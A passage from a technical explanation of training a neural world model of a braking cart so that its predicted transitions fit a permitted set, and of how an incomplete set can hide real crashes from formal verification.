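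A wrong high-level model could do more damage by making the network less accurate. Suppose that braking from (near, fast) leaves 70% of real carts fast and slows the other 30%. If the engineer permits only one next label, the network can satisfy the loss only by mispredicting at least 30% of these steps. The network would then be easier to check but a worse model of the cart. Permitting both labels would let it satisfy the loss without these errors.

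The conflict is more serious if the permitted set G omits a real crash. If a cart with hot brakes can go from (near, fast) to (contact, fast) and G leaves this transition out, the third term penalizes the network for predicting the crash correctly. Because such carts are rare, the ordinary prediction error may be too weak to offset the penalty. Training could then produce a network that never predicts the crash, and a proof of this could be sound for the network even though real carts can crash. An engineer should therefore fill G from data and physical knowledge before training, including transitions that would make the property fail. After training, the engineer should test the network's predictions on real or simulated crashes.

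An engineer could measure this tradeoff by training the same world model with and without the swap term. They could then compare how accurately each version predicts the environment, especially near crashes, and how many transition queries a verifier can refute for each within a fixed time.
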